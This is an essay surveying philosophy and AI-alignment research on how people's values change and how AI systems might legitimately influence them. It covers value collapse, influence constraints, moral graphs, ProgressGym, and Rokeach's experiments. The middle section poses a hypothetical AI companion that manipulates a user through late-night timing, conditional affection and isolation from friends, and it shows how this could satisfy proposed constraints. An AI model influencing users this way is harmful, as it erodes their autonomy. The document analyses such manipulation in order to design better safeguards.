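A recommender system that tracked Daniel during those weeks would have good statistical reasons to offer him something other than jazz. Even if it accurately estimated what he enjoyed, acting on that estimate could end his attempt to become a jazz lover. A defender of the fixed-target view could reply that Daniel has a stable preference for becoming one, and that the system should serve that preference instead. This would work for some people, such as Pettigrew's character Giang, who values seriousness but wishes he valued it slightly less. Giang can identify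 his target because he knows a friend, Gail, who has the balance right. Daniel can name jazz, but he can't say what he hopes to hear in it, and it may turn out to differ from what his friend hears.

Callard's account explains how someone can reasonably acquire a value without grasping it in advance. But it doesn't rule out that somebody else planted the person's first vague sense of the value. An advertiser, for example, would benefit from customers who felt they were missing something and worked hard to appreciate it.

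### How the change came about

*The Value Change Problem*, a series of essays by Ammann, argues that AI systems should neither cause illegitimate value change nor prevent legitimate value change. She borrows "legitimate" from political philosophy, where a law's legitimacy depends on how it was made, so a fairly elected parliament can legitimately pass a bad law. Ammann likewise judges how someone came to hold a value rather than whether the value is good, because a change in a person's values also changes the standards by which they would assess the change.

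Two more people in her example end up loving jazz. Elsa joins a cult that venerates jazz and uses drugs and psychological pressure to make its members love it. Finley had no view about jazz until a recommender system began showing them videos of it, and became obsessed within weeks. Most people would object to what happened to Elsa but not to what Daniel did, although both end up with the same value. Ammann traces the difference to self-determination, meaning how far the person directed the process and could have slowed, stopped or redirected it. Finley's case falls somewhere in between, because nobody coerced them, but they didn't set out to explore jazz and the platform chose the videos with its own revenue in mind.

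Hanna's talk with her friend does well on this test because she could have changed the subject, disagreed or asked someone else. The test also explains why it might matter that Diana can tell her trainer to stop.

Ammann's standard has trouble with changes that nobody can interrupt. A parent can't halt parenthood after six months, yet few people would call a parent's new values illegitimate. Ammann accepts that her standard will sometimes exclude good outcomes, and she wouldn't press a button that made everyone peaceful. She thinks giving up the standard would risk much worse. A harder problem is that manipulation often leaves people able to stop but removes their wish to. Finley, for example, could close the app at any time. "Could have stopped" therefore has to include being able to consider whether to stop, and Ammann doesn't offer a way to measure that. She presents self-determination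 as a starting point that needs testing against cases from parenting and education.

Her case against preventing legitimate change draws partly on Taylor, who connected freedom with how far people have determined the shape of their own lives. She adds John Stuart Mill's argument that people have often been wrong about what is right and valuable, so they should protect their ability to revise their views even while acting on their best current one. She also uses John Rawls's idea that a just society is one that people would design from behind a veil of ignorance, without knowing what position they would hold in it. They would want everyone to be free to change because they wouldn't know whether they would be the one who needed to.

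Both arguments support keeping revision possible, but some people want to limit their own revisions. Pettigrew retells Derek Parfit's story about Pyotr, a young Russian socialist who signs a document giving the estates he will inherit to the peasants who farm them. He makes his wife Anna promise never to cancel it, even if he later asks her to. Years later, he is no longer a socialist and asks her to cancel it. Parfit thinks she should refuse. People behind a veil of ignorance might well want to be able to make such arrangements.

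Hanna might have given her assistant a similar instruction in March, to keep her at work if her resolve ever weakened. But Anna only declines to undo a gift of land, and Pyotr remains free to think what he likes. Hanna's assistant would try every evening to keep her from changing her mind, which is what Mill's argument warns against.

An assistant can also hold people back without any such instruction. *The Intercepted Self* (Schiller, Signorelli and Stamatiou, 2025) discusses a definition on which a good AI assistant avoids actions that would surprise its user. This is sensible for booking trains, but applied to everything, it could mean that Daniel never heard any jazz. The definition partly remedies this by letting the assistant suggest something new if it asks permission first.

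### When an explicit value becomes a narrow one

Even someone who is free to change may stop noticing reasons to. Ammann explains this using the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen's idea of value collapse. What people value directs their attention. When a school sums up learning in a grade average, students and teachers attend to whatever raises the average, and pay less attention to curiosity or wisdom. Every measure leaves something out, and people would normally correct it once they noticed what was missing. But because they now attend mainly to what affects the measure, they notice what it omits less often. Eventually they treat the average as if it captured everything school was meant to achieve.

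Measures are both useful and dangerous because they leave out context. Ammann cites the historian Theodore Porter, who observed that this omission makes numbers easy to use in new settings. A grade lets an employer compare a history graduate with a chemistry graduate. Ammann expects AI to make collapse worse, both by pursuing measures more effectively and by bringing them into more of life. In hiring, for example, a human recruiter may meet an unusual candidate and realise that the job needs something the advertisement didn't mention. A program that ranks applications by the firm's existing criteria will apply them more consistently, but it will give a low rank to the application that might have led the firm to change them. Ammann supports this prediction with examples and a plausible mechanism, but not with measurements.

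Taylor thinks that making a value explicit can deepen it, and Nguyen thinks that it can thin it out. Both could be right about Hanna. The phrase "avoiding home" let her distinguish the Monday she spent on her proposal from the Thursday she spent on messages. If the assistant then turned her new aim into a target of two evenings at home a week, with a tick for each, the tick would hide that distinction. She might spend both evenings answering messages on the sofa and feel that she had done what she set out to do.

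Both words and numbers can deepen or narrow a person's values. A man who counts his drinks for a month may learn something about himself, and a woman who decides that she is "a people-pleaser" may stop looking for any other explanation of her kindness. The choice between words and numbers seems to matter less than whether people can still notice when a description no longer fits the value, and can then change the description. On Taylor's account, an articulation has to stay faithful to a sense of importance that the person already has, so the person can check it against that sense. Checking becomes harder when a score also determines someone's pay or what an assistant maximises. A value model in words, such as a moral graph built from people's own statements of what they care about, can hold more distinctions than a row of ticks. But it could also narrow Hanna's values if the assistant pursued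 the wording and never invited her to revise it.

### Limits on influence, as formulas

Kanwal and Tran try to turn concerns like these into mathematics in their "Constructive Alignment" framework. Their four layers of preference, from short-term wants to abstract values, form part of a single process:

(xₜ₊₁, θₜ₊₁, bₜ₊₁) ~ P(· | xₜ, θₜ, bₜ, aₜ, mₜ)

Here x is the state of the world, θ the person's preferences and b their beliefs about the world. The next values of all three depend, with some randomness, on their present values, on the system's action a, and on m, which is how the system presents information and asks questions. For example, Hanna's assistant might decline an invitation and report either "evening protected" or "dinner with your sister declined". The action is the same, but only the second message is likely to make her reconsider.

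A trajectory, τ, is a whole history of these variables up to a final time T. Kanwal and Tran limit the system's policy with five constraints, which they call meta-preferences.

**Inner coherence** limits conflict between the layers:

J_coh(τ) = Σₜ γᵗ D_coh(θₜ, sₜ) ≤ ε_coh

D_coh measures how far the layers disagree about what to do in the current situation s, which consists of x and b. The factor γ can make conflict further in the future count for less, and ε_coh is the total allowed. Kanwal and Tran have in mind someone who works to support a family and whose work is damaging the family, so that the goal needs revising. But revising a goal often brings conflict. Suppose Hanna's conflict is 0.2 a week while she believes in her ambition, rises to 0.6 for four weeks after she begins to doubt it, and then settles at 0.1. Over the ten weeks from when her doubt begins, with no discounting, the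 total is 3.0, compared with 2.0 if nobody had raised the question. If ε_coh were 2.5, the assistant would not be allowed to raise the question.

**Reflective endorsement** requires that the person should not, at the end, wish that things had gone differently:

J_refl(τ) = D_refl(τ; θ_T) ≤ ε_refl

D_refl is high if the person, judging by their final preferences θ_T, would have preferred some readily available alternative to what happened.

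**Bounded influence** compares the person's development under the system's policy π with a baseline policy π₀:

Δ(t) = d(E_π[θₜ], E_π₀[θₜ]), with Σₜ Δ(t) ≤ B and Δ(t) ≤ δ_max at every t

E stands for the expected value and d for a measure of distance, so Δ(t) is the gap between the average preferences that the two policies would produce at time t. B is a budget for the sum of these gaps over time. The baseline might be minimal intervention or, in education, a human tutor. If Daniel's liking for jazz would have stayed at 0 out of 10, and a system helps raise it by a point a week, the gaps over ten weeks add up to 55. If his liking then stays at 10, each later week adds another 10, so even a welcome change will eventually exhaust a fixed budget if it lasts.

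Kanwal and Tran intend δ_max to limit the speed of change, but as written it limits the distance from the baseline. With δ_max at 2, Daniel's liking could never rise above 2, even over thirty years. A speed limit would have to cap how much the gap grows from one step to the next. The formula also compares averages, so it can miss changes that cancel out. If θ is a position on a political scale, a system equally likely to move someone five points left or right leaves the average unchanged, and the measured influence is zero.

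**Epistemic integrity** covers the beliefs that feed into preferences. For each such belief, the expected error must not grow:

E[error(bₜ₊₁)] ≤ error(bₜ)

This applies to factual mistakes, not moral disagreement. In earlier research, Kanwal and Tran found that inaccurate folk theories can shape what students want from their education, and that correcting those theories changes what they want. Hanna's belief that she is ambitious fits less well, because Kanwal and Tran define b as beliefs about the world. If Taylor's constitutive claim holds for her, there was no settled fact in March for her to be wrong about.

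**Empowerment under uncertainty** means that the less sure the system is of what a person wants, the more it should preserve that person's options. Kanwal and Tran don't give this principle its own formula. Other researchers often measure empowerment by how much information a person's actions carry about what happens next, which is roughly how much control the person has. Kanwal and Tran want it to also cover the person's ability to form new beliefs and preferences.

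### A manipulation that its victim approves of

Suppose an AI companion, instead of a cult, influences Elsa. It messages her late at night when she is tired. Its replies are affectionate when she praises jazz and curt when she mentions friends who dislike it. After a year she loves jazz, has dropped those friends, and tells everyone that the companion changed her life for the better.

Her final preferences favour everything that happened, so D_refl is zero and the policy satisfies reflective endorsement even with zero tolerance. A clumsier manipulation that left her with doubts would have failed the constraint. Reflective endorsement therefore has the same weakness as the final-reward objective, since under both a system gains by shaping whoever grades it.

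Asking Elsa whether she approves of being someone who loves jazz would probably not help, because people's preferences about their own preferences often change along with the preferences themselves, as Pettigrew notes in *Autonomy for Changing Selves* (2021). He has also examined the reasoning "I'll be glad I did it" with the example of Deborah, who has a virus. If she conceives now, her child will very probably develop an aggressive cancer at around forty, a risk she can avoid by waiting three months. She would come to love whichever child she had and be glad to have had that one, but this gives her no good reason to conceive now, because her later gladness doesn't reflect how strongly she prefers to wait at the time of the decision.

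Reflective endorsement can also rule out changes that seem fine. Another of Pettigrew's characters, Cheragh, is thinking of writing a novel. Writing it would raise her literary standards so far that she would wish she hadn't, but if she doesn't write it, her standards will stay as they are and she will wish she had. With zero tolerance, an assistant could neither help her write the book nor let her leave it unwritten.

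The other constraints only partly make up for this. Inner coherence doesn't protect Elsa, because by the end of the year her wants, goals and idea of herself all agree. Epistemic integrity would have protected Bob, whose conspiracy theories are false, but the companion needn't have told Elsa anything untrue, since it changed her mostly through the warmth and timing of its messages. Bounded influence would catch the companion if Elsa changed enough compared with a year without it, but it would also catch a system that had helped Daniel, since he changed as much as she did.

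The empowerment requirement comes closest to identifying what is wrong, because Elsa has lost friends who might have led her to reconsider. But Kanwal and Tran give empowerment more weight when the system is less certain what the person wants. Once Elsa is thoroughly converted, her signals are clear and consistent, so the system can be confident about her preferences, and the requirement weakens just when she needs it.

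Together the constraints would exclude much crude manipulation, especially if it were rapid or relied on lies. They could still allow manipulation that is slow and truthful, because none of them directly restricts how a system influences someone. Designers could add such a restriction using m, which records how the system presents things. They could prohibit some values of m, such as affection that depends on agreement or appeals timed for when the user is tired. They could also require that the influence still work when the user knows about it. Daniel's concerts would easily pass that test. The companion's midnight messages might fail it if each one explained why it was sent at that hour.

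### Who sets the limits

Kanwal and Tran don't specify the tolerances, the baseline, or the measures of distance and error. They chose the five constraints themselves and accept that other sets are possible, although the name "meta-preferences" suggests that the constraints belong to the user.

The limit's effect depends heavily on B and the baseline. If the baseline is inaction and B is zero, the system is not allowed to shift the user's average preferences at all, which is close to Carroll and colleagues' objective that permits no influence. If B is large enough, the limit has no practical effect. Inaction is also a poor baseline for someone whose life was already going badly. Kanwal and Tran give addiction, violence and discrimination as cases where a system may have to intervene to protect a person's agency.

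A company that earns more when people stay longer has an interest in a loose influence budget and a favorable baseline, such as comparing its companion with a rival's instead of with no companion. Users know their own lives better, and Hanna might reasonably want a small budget for politics and a large one for learning the piano. But her opinion about how much influence to accept is one of her preferences, so an assistant that stood to gain could lead her to accept more. A regulator would be harder for the assistant to influence, but a single budget for everybody would suit neither a patient who goes into therapy in order to change nor a lonely fifteen-year-old.

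A regulator might set outer limits and prohibit certain means, and users might choose tighter limits for themselves, on dates that the system can't influence. Kanwal and Tran think that the requirements should grow with a system's influence, so a route planner would face almost none. Somebody independent of the developer would have to check whether a companion like Elsa's stayed within its budget. That means estimating what Elsa would have come to care about without the companion, which nobody can observe for a single person.

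## Learning how people revise their values

Limits on influence restrict how far a system may change someone, but they don't identify which changes that person would consider improvements. Some researchers want evidence about which changes are improvements, so they ask people which moves from one value to another make someone wiser, or look for the direction of moral change in centuries of old texts. If either method worked, Hanna's assistant would have evidence about the change in her values between March and June, as well as about her values in each month.

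### Values cards and the interview

*What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman, 2024) describes Moral Graph Elicitation, a process that collects values from many people, asks them which values are wiser than others, and produces a "moral graph" that developers could use to train a language model. Klingefjord and Edelman belong to the Meaning Alignment Institute, a research organisation, and Lowe was a researcher at OpenAI for most of the project. They drew on Taylor and the philosopher Ruth Chang. They reject averaging people's values or picking the most popular ones, because people's values change productively as they learn, and an average would lose what only a few people have recently understood.

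They define values as "criteria, used in choice, which are not merely instrumental". Suppose someone is choosing a restaurant for dinner with an old friend and wants one that is open and that is quiet enough for a close conversation. Only the second criterion reflects a value, because the person cherishes closeness but not opening hours.

A values card records what a person pays attention to when a value guides their choice. It has a title, a short summary and a list of these considerations, which Klingefjord and colleagues call attentional policies. Cards can separate values that share a name. Three people who value "honesty" may have three different cards because one looks for doubts about the evidence, another for ways a listener could misunderstand, and the third for a bodily sense of meaning what they say.

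Few people talk about their values like this, so a chatbot running on GPT-4 interviews them. Each participant picks one of three questions a user might ask ChatGPT. The questions concern a Christian girl considering an abortion, a parent whose ten-year-old won't do his homework, and the weapons used by the rioters of 6 January. The participant explains what ChatGPT should consider when it answers. If they offer a rule or a slogan, the chatbot may ask what good thing the rule protects, when they have lived by it, or whom they admire for doing so. The chatbot then drafts a card, which the participant can edit. If the card closely matches one already in the collection, the participant sees the existing card and says how well it fits. In the trial, 97% of participants ended up with a card.

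Klingefjord and colleagues print one interview in full. The participant begins by writing that abortion is murder. When the chatbot asks for a personal story, the participant remembers thinking they were pregnant at college and says they would have had an abortion then. They explain that they have since matured in their faith and are no longer pro-choice. The chatbot drafts a card called "Religious Adherence", under which ChatGPT would help users keep to their own religious beliefs. The participant objects that they could never encourage anyone to follow a false religion. The chatbot replies that the card wouldn't guide ChatGPT's conversations with all users, even though the exercise was meant to produce a target for a shared model. The participant finally accepts the card, "but only with fellow Christians", and the chatbot thanks them for submitting it, although the card doesn't include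 that condition.

The interview drew out more than the slogan. The participant also described having revised their values and gave some of the reasons, but a values card leaves this out because it records only what the person cares about now.

### Which value is wiser

The graph gets its information about change from a later step. Klingefjord and colleagues call one value wiser than another in a given context if someone who has learned to choose by the first no longer needs the second there. The wiser value may clarify what was important about the old one, or balance it against other concerns. This is a version of Taylor's reasoning by transitions, and it also needs no final standard of worth.

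The definition excludes a "shift in focus", in which someone decides that something different is important. On the parenting question, participants agreed that moving from "Inspiring Discipline" to "Igniting Curiosity" was a gain in wisdom, because both are meant to produce a sense of achievement and igniting curiosity does so more effectively. Moving from curiosity to a healthy family environment would be a shift in focus, because these are different goods and neither explains what was important about the other.

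Participants vote on short stories, written by GPT-4, about invented people who move from one card to another. GPT-4 works out what both values were really about, then what the person came to understand about the earlier value, then how the things they used to look for have changed. Each participant reads three stories on themes close to their own card and says whether the person became wiser. If enough of them agree, the team adds an arrow to the graph from the old value to the new one. The Meaning Alignment Institute's *OpenAI x DFT*, the first report on the trial, adds that the team dropped an arrow if a substantial minority thought it should point the other way or the votes were widely scattered.

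### A small graph worked by hand

Suppose the context is "when someone asks for help with long working hours", and participants have written four cards: Stamina, Loyalty to Colleagues, Pride in Good Work, and Knowing What the Work Is For. Voters accept three arrows. Stamina and Loyalty both point to Pride, and Pride points to Knowing.

Klingefjord and colleagues rank cards with PageRank, an algorithm first used to rank web pages. In a simple version, every card starts with 0.15 points and passes on 85% of its total score, split equally among its outgoing arrows.

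| Card | Arrows pointing to it | Calculation | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stamina | 0 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Loyalty to Colleagues | 0 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Pride in Good Work | 2 | 0.15 + 0.85 × (0.15 + 0.15) | 0.405 |
| Knowing What the Work Is For | 1 | 0.15 + 0.85 × 0.405 | 0.494 |

PageRank puts Knowing first, although counting arrows would put Pride first. This is because the people who preferred Pride to Stamina or Loyalty indirectly support any value that improves on Pride. Klingefjord and colleagues compare this to filling a job by asking everyone for the best person they know and following the referrals.

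A less popular value can therefore win, but the last arrow in a chain strongly affects the ranking. If voters accepted one more story, in which someone moves from Knowing to a new card called Accepting My Limits, the new card would score 0.57 and come first, even though nobody had compared it with Stamina or Loyalty. The ranking assumes that "wiser than" carries over from one step to the next. Klingefjord and colleagues think their results support this for a single step and want more research on longer chains.

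Hanna's change of mind would be hard to show on such a graph. She doesn't cherish avoiding home, so it would not get a card. A move from a card about achievement to one about evenings with her family would probably count as a shift in focus, which the graph would leave out. The method suits Hanna less well than it suits people who find a better way to honour something they already cared about, because she revised her view of her own motives.

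### The trial with 500 Americans

Klingefjord and colleagues tried the process on 500 people representative of the United States in age, sex and political affiliation. The median participant took 15 minutes. After merging duplicates, the team had 85 values and 100 arrows. The arrows formed only one small cycle, a loop in which each value counts as wiser than the one before.

In surveys afterwards, 89.1% of participants said they felt well represented. The Institute reports that 71% said the process had clarified their thinking. For comparison, the team ran two 300-person consultations on Pol.is, a platform where participants vote on one another's statements. Moral Graph Elicitation scored higher on every relevant survey question.

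They also checked whether the method ranks values higher when they come from people with relevant experience. They found 60 conversations on the abortion question in which the participant had had or considered an abortion. The most common card in these conversations, "Informed Autonomy", appeared in 22% of them, or about 13. As more votes came in, this card rose in the PageRank ranking but fell slightly in a ranking by simple vote count. The method should work this way, but this result covers only one card on one question.

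The approval figures are high, but participants were judging an interview and a set of cards, not a model trained on the result. The Institute expects satisfaction to fall once moral graphs have consequences that some people dislike. When participants saw where their own card had ended up, 89% thought its position was fair. An appendix to the paper cites this result as evidence that people whose value ranked as less wise endorsed the winning value ahead of their own, but someone can think their card's position is fair and still prefer their own value.

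The 71% figure also has several possible explanations. A participant who feels clearer may have discovered a value they already had, decided on one they had not yet settled, or adopted the chatbot's wording because it was well put.

### Invented people and their invented reasons

In Taylor's account, Joe trusts his new view of his love for Anne because he knows which confusion he cleared up to reach it. Participants in the trial had no such knowledge. They judged fictional strangers, whose reasons came from a language model instructed to make the change look like a gain in wisdom.

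This matters because a good writer can make a change in the opposite direction look wise too. For example, a story could describe a mother who relied on her son's curiosity, watched him drop every hobby when it got difficult, and realised that he needed discipline to enjoy anything for long. If readers agreed that she had become wiser, the arrow between discipline and curiosity would depend more on the story than on the values. To test this, researchers could show each version to a different half of the participants. Klingefjord and colleagues accept that the results may reflect the model's biases, and that researchers need to find out how far a convincing story can sway people. They suggest that accounts of actual changes from users' conversations might one day replace the invented ones.

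A defender could answer that people often learn from fiction and from other people's lives, and that the arrows need agreement from many readers. This reasonably defends the graph as a record of which changes Americans find sensible, but an assistant needs evidence about Hanna herself to judge whether she improved on her view in March.

The graph also stays as it was when the interviews ended. Klingefjord and colleagues describe the aim as taking "a snapshot of what humans care about" and training a model to care about the same things. OpenAI's grant programme funded the trial, and its *Democratic inputs to AI grant program update* reports that many of the ten teams found that public views changed often. The Institute planned to keep updating the graph whenever users found that a model had handled something badly.

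The paper also expresses the hope that a very capable AI could add cards and arrows for people to check. It sets three conditions: the AI must not be able to invent good-sounding reasons for any change at all, people must still be able to follow the reasoning, and a long series of individually sound steps must not lead to a bizarre result. The trial does not show that the first condition holds, because GPT-4 was asked to write plausible reasons.

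### From a graph to a trained model

Klingefjord and colleagues suggest two ways to train on a moral graph. Human or automated raters could judge how well a model's answers express the top card for the context. Alternatively, a model could write one answer for each card, and developers could rank the answers by the cards' positions. The resulting pairs of better and worse answers would be ordinary training data for RLHF. A reward model fitted to them would score curiosity above discipline. The scores would not record that people had moved from discipline to curiosity, or why, so the system would learn the outcome of the revision but not how to revise.

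In their paper, Klingefjord and colleagues demonstrated the graph by prompting GPT-4 to look up suitable cards during a conversation. They said they were fine-tuning a model on a larger graph. A proposal on Manifund, a website for funding projects, described a similar plan that would take four to six months and produce a public dataset, a trained model and a paper.

The Meaning Alignment Institute's *WiseLLama-8B*, a small language model from 2024, uses the format of the cards without any votes on which changes make people wiser, and its documentation describes no moral graph. Its developers trained a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 on synthetic conversations about harmful, painful or exploratory questions. The considerations that deserved attention in each situation came from another model instead of interviews. WiseLLama marks which parts of its answers draw on which consideration, so a reader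 can check them.

### Thick models of value

Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman have since joined Tan Zhi-Xuan, who led the work on the preferentist approach, and many others in a wider programme. Edelman, Tan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Full-Stack Alignment* that developers should align institutions as well as AI systems with what people value. A user may want meaningful connection, but a platform counts daily active users and investors look at quarterly revenue, so information about what the user wanted is lost at each level.

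They blame this partly on how designers represent values. A preference ranking can record that a society once accepted slavery and later rejected it, but not what made the change an improvement. Plain text, such as an instruction to "be helpful", can express anything but leaves too much open. If a student asks for the answers to a take-home exam, the instruction doesn't settle whether being helpful means providing them, refusing, or explaining the concepts.

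They propose an alternative they call thick models of value, which set rules for what can count as a value and how values relate, without fixing which values people should hold, much as a grammar constrains sentences without determining what people say. Values cards are one example, because they exclude merely instrumental criteria. Another possible rule is that a new value must improve on an old one from the point of view of the person who holds it, perhaps by correcting an error or omission or by resolving a conflict. Someone torn between honesty and tact might come to think in terms of respect for the other person, which helps explain when honesty should take priority and when tact should.

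One application is an assistant that acts as a steward of its user's values. If a user says they want to live healthily, the assistant asks what they care about in being healthy rather than immediately optimising their blood tests. The answer might be energy and enjoyment of movement. Hanna's assistant might have asked in March what she hoped her long hours would bring her, and recorded her answer in a form she could inspect and dispute.

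But the assistant's question could also suggest the answer. Edelman and colleagues criticise plain-text methods because, after a long conversation, it is hard to tell what users would have said unprompted from suggestions they merely accepted. The same problem applies to the steward's questions and the interviews behind the moral graph. A rule about the form of an improvement offers limited protection, because Elsa's AI companion could describe her year as a gain in wisdom, in which she used to want many friends and then understood that she had really wanted depth. Edelman and colleagues list the difference between genuine moral help and subtle manipulation as an open research question.

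An engineer could also object that the programme gives no training mechanism. It specifies what a good representation of values should contain, but not what quantity to optimise or how a model would learn to recognise an improvement. Edelman and colleagues largely concede this, describing thick models as "still mostly theoretical", with few implementations. They do point to possible components, including formal models of how agents learn social norms, and training that assesses a model's reasoning as well as its final answers. The objection therefore shows that the programme is unfinished rather than mistaken, but nobody can yet test whether a system built this way would handle Hanna's change of mind better than a text profile she could edit.

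### Nine centuries of moral change

History offers a record of real changes in values. In *ProgressGym*, Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) propose that AI systems should learn from this record how moral progress happens. They worry that systems trained on present-day judgements will reinforce present-day moral mistakes, just as a system built in an age of slavery might have helped to preserve slavery.

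They gathered 38 gigabytes of text from 1221 to 2022, including books, newspapers, speeches and legal documents. For each of the nine centuries, they trained two versions of Meta's Llama 3, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, which makes 18 models. Each model stands in for the people of its century. To measure a model's values, they asked it several thousand questions and condensed the answers into 19 numbers, covering loyalty, fairness and worldview, among others. They compared two models by cosine similarity, which is 1 when the two sets of numbers have the same proportions.

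An AI system passes through the centuries in order and faces one of three tasks.

- In Follow, it has to match the values of each century as it arrives. A perfect score is 8.
- In Predict, it sees the same evidence but scores more for resembling later centuries. A perfect score is 45.
- In Coevolve, the stand-in for the public also learns from the AI system's answers, so a system that repeats old values can hold the public back. The score, again out of 45, depends on how far the public's values progress.

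Qiu and colleagues tested two families of methods. Lifelong methods retrain the system on each new century's preferences. Extrapolative methods project the trend forward and train the system on the predicted preferences. Each preference is a choice between two answers, coded as −1 or +1. If people chose −1 in the seventeenth century and +1 in the eighteenth, a straight line through those values gives +3 for the nineteenth. The method treats this as a strong preference for the +1 answer and includes the comparison three times in the training data.

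They combined each method with RLHF and with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on comparisons without fitting a separate reward model. The table gives the scores with DPO. Where they ran two variants, it gives the better one's score.

| Method | Follow (of 8) | Predict (of 45) | Coevolve (of 45) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lifelong | 7.03 | 31.68 | 36.65 |
| Extrapolative, one century ahead | 6.95 | 31.33 | 36.54 |
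| Extrapolative, two centuries ahead | 6.68 | 30.07 | 38.96 |

With DPO, the lifelong method, which only keeps up with the present, scored higher on Predict than either method designed to predict. The more elaborate of those two extrapolation methods scored highest on Coevolve, but the lifelong method with RLHF came close, at 38.65. RLHF's other results were erratic. Its scores on Follow ranged from 0.58 to 6.75, and combining it with extrapolation on Coevolve destroyed the model's ability to follow instructions. Qiu and colleagues used only the smaller models for these tests and call the results exploratory.

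An example shows why extrapolation can fail. By the formula in their theorem, the two-century method fits a parabola to the last three centuries. Suppose people accept slavery in one century (−1) and reject it in the next two (+1 and +1). The parabola through those points turns downwards and reaches −5 two centuries later, so the method strongly predicts that slavery will come back into favour. The method still scored best on Coevolve, possibly because the historical models differ too little for such errors to lower its score much. In the team's comparison, the models' answers on basic morality stayed similar across all nine centuries.

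### Whether later values are better values

Qiu and colleagues describe their approach as neutral about the direction of progress, but the scoring for Predict and Coevolve gives higher scores to systems that resemble later centuries, whatever people in those centuries believed. It replaces the system's similarity to each century with its highest similarity to that century or any later one, and then adds up the results. With three centuries, a system whose similarities are 0.9, 0.5 and 0.5 scores 0.9 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.9, while one with 0.5, 0.5 and 0.9 scores 0.9 + 0.9 + 0.9 = 2.7. In 1850, a system would have gained by anticipating the abolition of slavery, but also by anticipating the enthusiasm for eugenics in the early twentieth century.

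Qiu and colleagues find that religion features most strongly in the texts from the sixteenth century and falls sharply after the seventeenth. A secular reader may see this same decline as progress and a devout reader may see it as a loss. To judge the transition as Taylor does, we need to know what people got wrong before it. A sequence of positions doesn't show that, but the arguments in old pamphlets and court cases might.

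The models are also weak stand-ins for people of the past. Their training texts are overwhelmingly in English, and the mix of sources changes over time, so a trend may partly reflect which documents survive. A modern language model cleaned the texts and converted older English into modern English. The thirteenth-century model's output on how God relates to the King is that in many monarchies people often consider the King to be appointed by God, which sounds more like a modern encyclopedia than a medieval subject. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that these models are limited in how well they reflect historical values.

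They also regard new moral concepts as a basic difficulty. Extrapolation can make people's answers to an existing question stronger or weaker, but it can't add a new question. Before the 1970s there was no common English term for sexual harassment, so a survey from 1950 could not have asked about it by name, and no trend in the answers would have produced the concept. This is the new-distinctions claim applied to a whole society. Qiu and colleagues suggest that AI systems might help by doing moral philosophy. This would reintroduce reasons, which people would then have to judge, as they judged the stories behind the moral graph.

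### Work on moving targets since 2025

Surveys from 2026 treat value change as a regular part of alignment research. *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens* (2026) groups ProgressGym with a proposal to judge a system by how satisfied the affected parties are over a whole course of events, instead of after each answer.

*Beyond Static Models* (2026) describes "continual alignment", which updates a model as laws, norms and users change. Training minimises a total of roughly this form:

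current preference loss + λ × (distance from earlier aligned behaviour) − γ × (use of past preferences)

The number λ sets how strongly training keeps the model close to what it learned before. Suppose the assistant protects x evenings a week for Hanna's home life. She now wants two, and the earlier model protected none. If training minimises (x − 2)² + λx², the answer is x = 2/(1 + λ). The assistant then protects two evenings a week when λ is 0, one when λ is 1, and an average of half an evening when λ is 3.

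A high λ keeps Hanna close to her March values, while a low one lets the assistant follow any change, including one caused by a manipulator. Neither setting accounts for why she changed. There is a good reason not to set λ to zero everywhere. *Positive Alignment* (2026), a survey of ways to design AI for human flourishing, notes that a model's values need some stability because hostile users try to talk it into harmful behaviour.

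*Moral Change or Noise?* comes closer to explaining why people's judgements change. Some participants whose moral judgements shifted may have been working out their preferences as they answered. If so, their later answers are the better guide, because they reflect a more considered view. For other people, developers might prefer the answers given when the person had weighed all the information, even if those came earlier. The paper concludes that developers have to understand how a person's preferences changed before they can choose which ones to follow. They could start by keeping people's own accounts of these changes, such as the one the participant gave in the abortion interview, which the values card left out.

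## Evidence on whether stating values changes them

Psychologists have tried to change people's values in experiments since the 1960s, and several of their methods involve having people put a value into words. The results bear most directly on the causal claim that stating a value tends to change it. A good test needs a comparison group that didn't state the value and a retest late enough that participants aren't just repeating what they said an hour earlier. Few experiments have had such a late retest.

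### Students who ranked freedom above equality

The best-known experiments are by Milton Rokeach, an American psychologist who began this work at Michigan State University in 1966. He measured values by asking people to rank 18 of them by importance, such as freedom, equality and a world at peace. *Feedback of Information as a Determinant of Value Change* (McLellan, 1974) describes the main experiment, which used students at two of the university's residential colleges.

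1. Each student ranked the 18 values and guessed how other students at the university ranked them on average.
2. The experimenter showed the students the actual averages, from 298 of their peers. Freedom came first and equality eleventh. The experimenter commented that students apparently cared much more about their own freedom than about other people's.
3. The students marked how far they sympathised with the civil rights movement. They then saw a second table, in which opponents of the movement ranked equality very low and active supporters ranked it above freedom. The experimenter suggested that the opponents might be indifferent to everyone's freedom but their own.
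4. The students compared their own rankings with the tables, and marked which of their rankings they were satisfied with.

A control group only ranked the values. Rokeach retested both groups after three weeks, after three to five months and after 15 to 17 months. Freedom and equality generally rose in the experimental group's rankings, with no similar change in the control group. The experimental group's attitudes on race had also moved further towards equality by the two later retests. As late as 21 months after the session, people in the experimental group were more likely than those in the control group to do things like join the NAACP, a civil rights organisation.

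Rokeach wrote in 1971 that the method makes people aware of inconsistencies that already exist below the level of consciousness. On this account, a student who already has a settled view of herself as fair-minded notices that she ranked equality eleventh, feels dissatisfied with herself and moves it up to match that view.

McLellan tested which parts of the procedure were necessary. He had 300 students rank the values, assigned them at random three weeks later to one of four versions of the session or to a control group, and retested them after another four weeks. The procedure worked even when students didn't rank their own values during the session. But students who didn't see their peers' rankings showed no significant change, and neither did those who saw all the figures but wrote their own interpretation instead of hearing the experimenter's.

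The students who wrote their own interpretation matter most for Charles Taylor's argument, because they did the articulating themselves. With 300 students split among five groups, McLellan could have missed a small effect. Still, a pointed interpretation from someone in authority seems to have changed students' values more than their own interpretations did. McLellan denied that this was persuasion and compared the experimenter to a catalyst, but *Attitude Change and Values* (Brown, 1972), a thesis from the same department, calls Rokeach's interpretation a "persuasive message". Ordinary persuasion could produce similar results. In 1972, Hollen gave students an excerpt from a speech praising "a world of beauty". They ranked that value higher afterwards, and the change persisted among those retested a month later.

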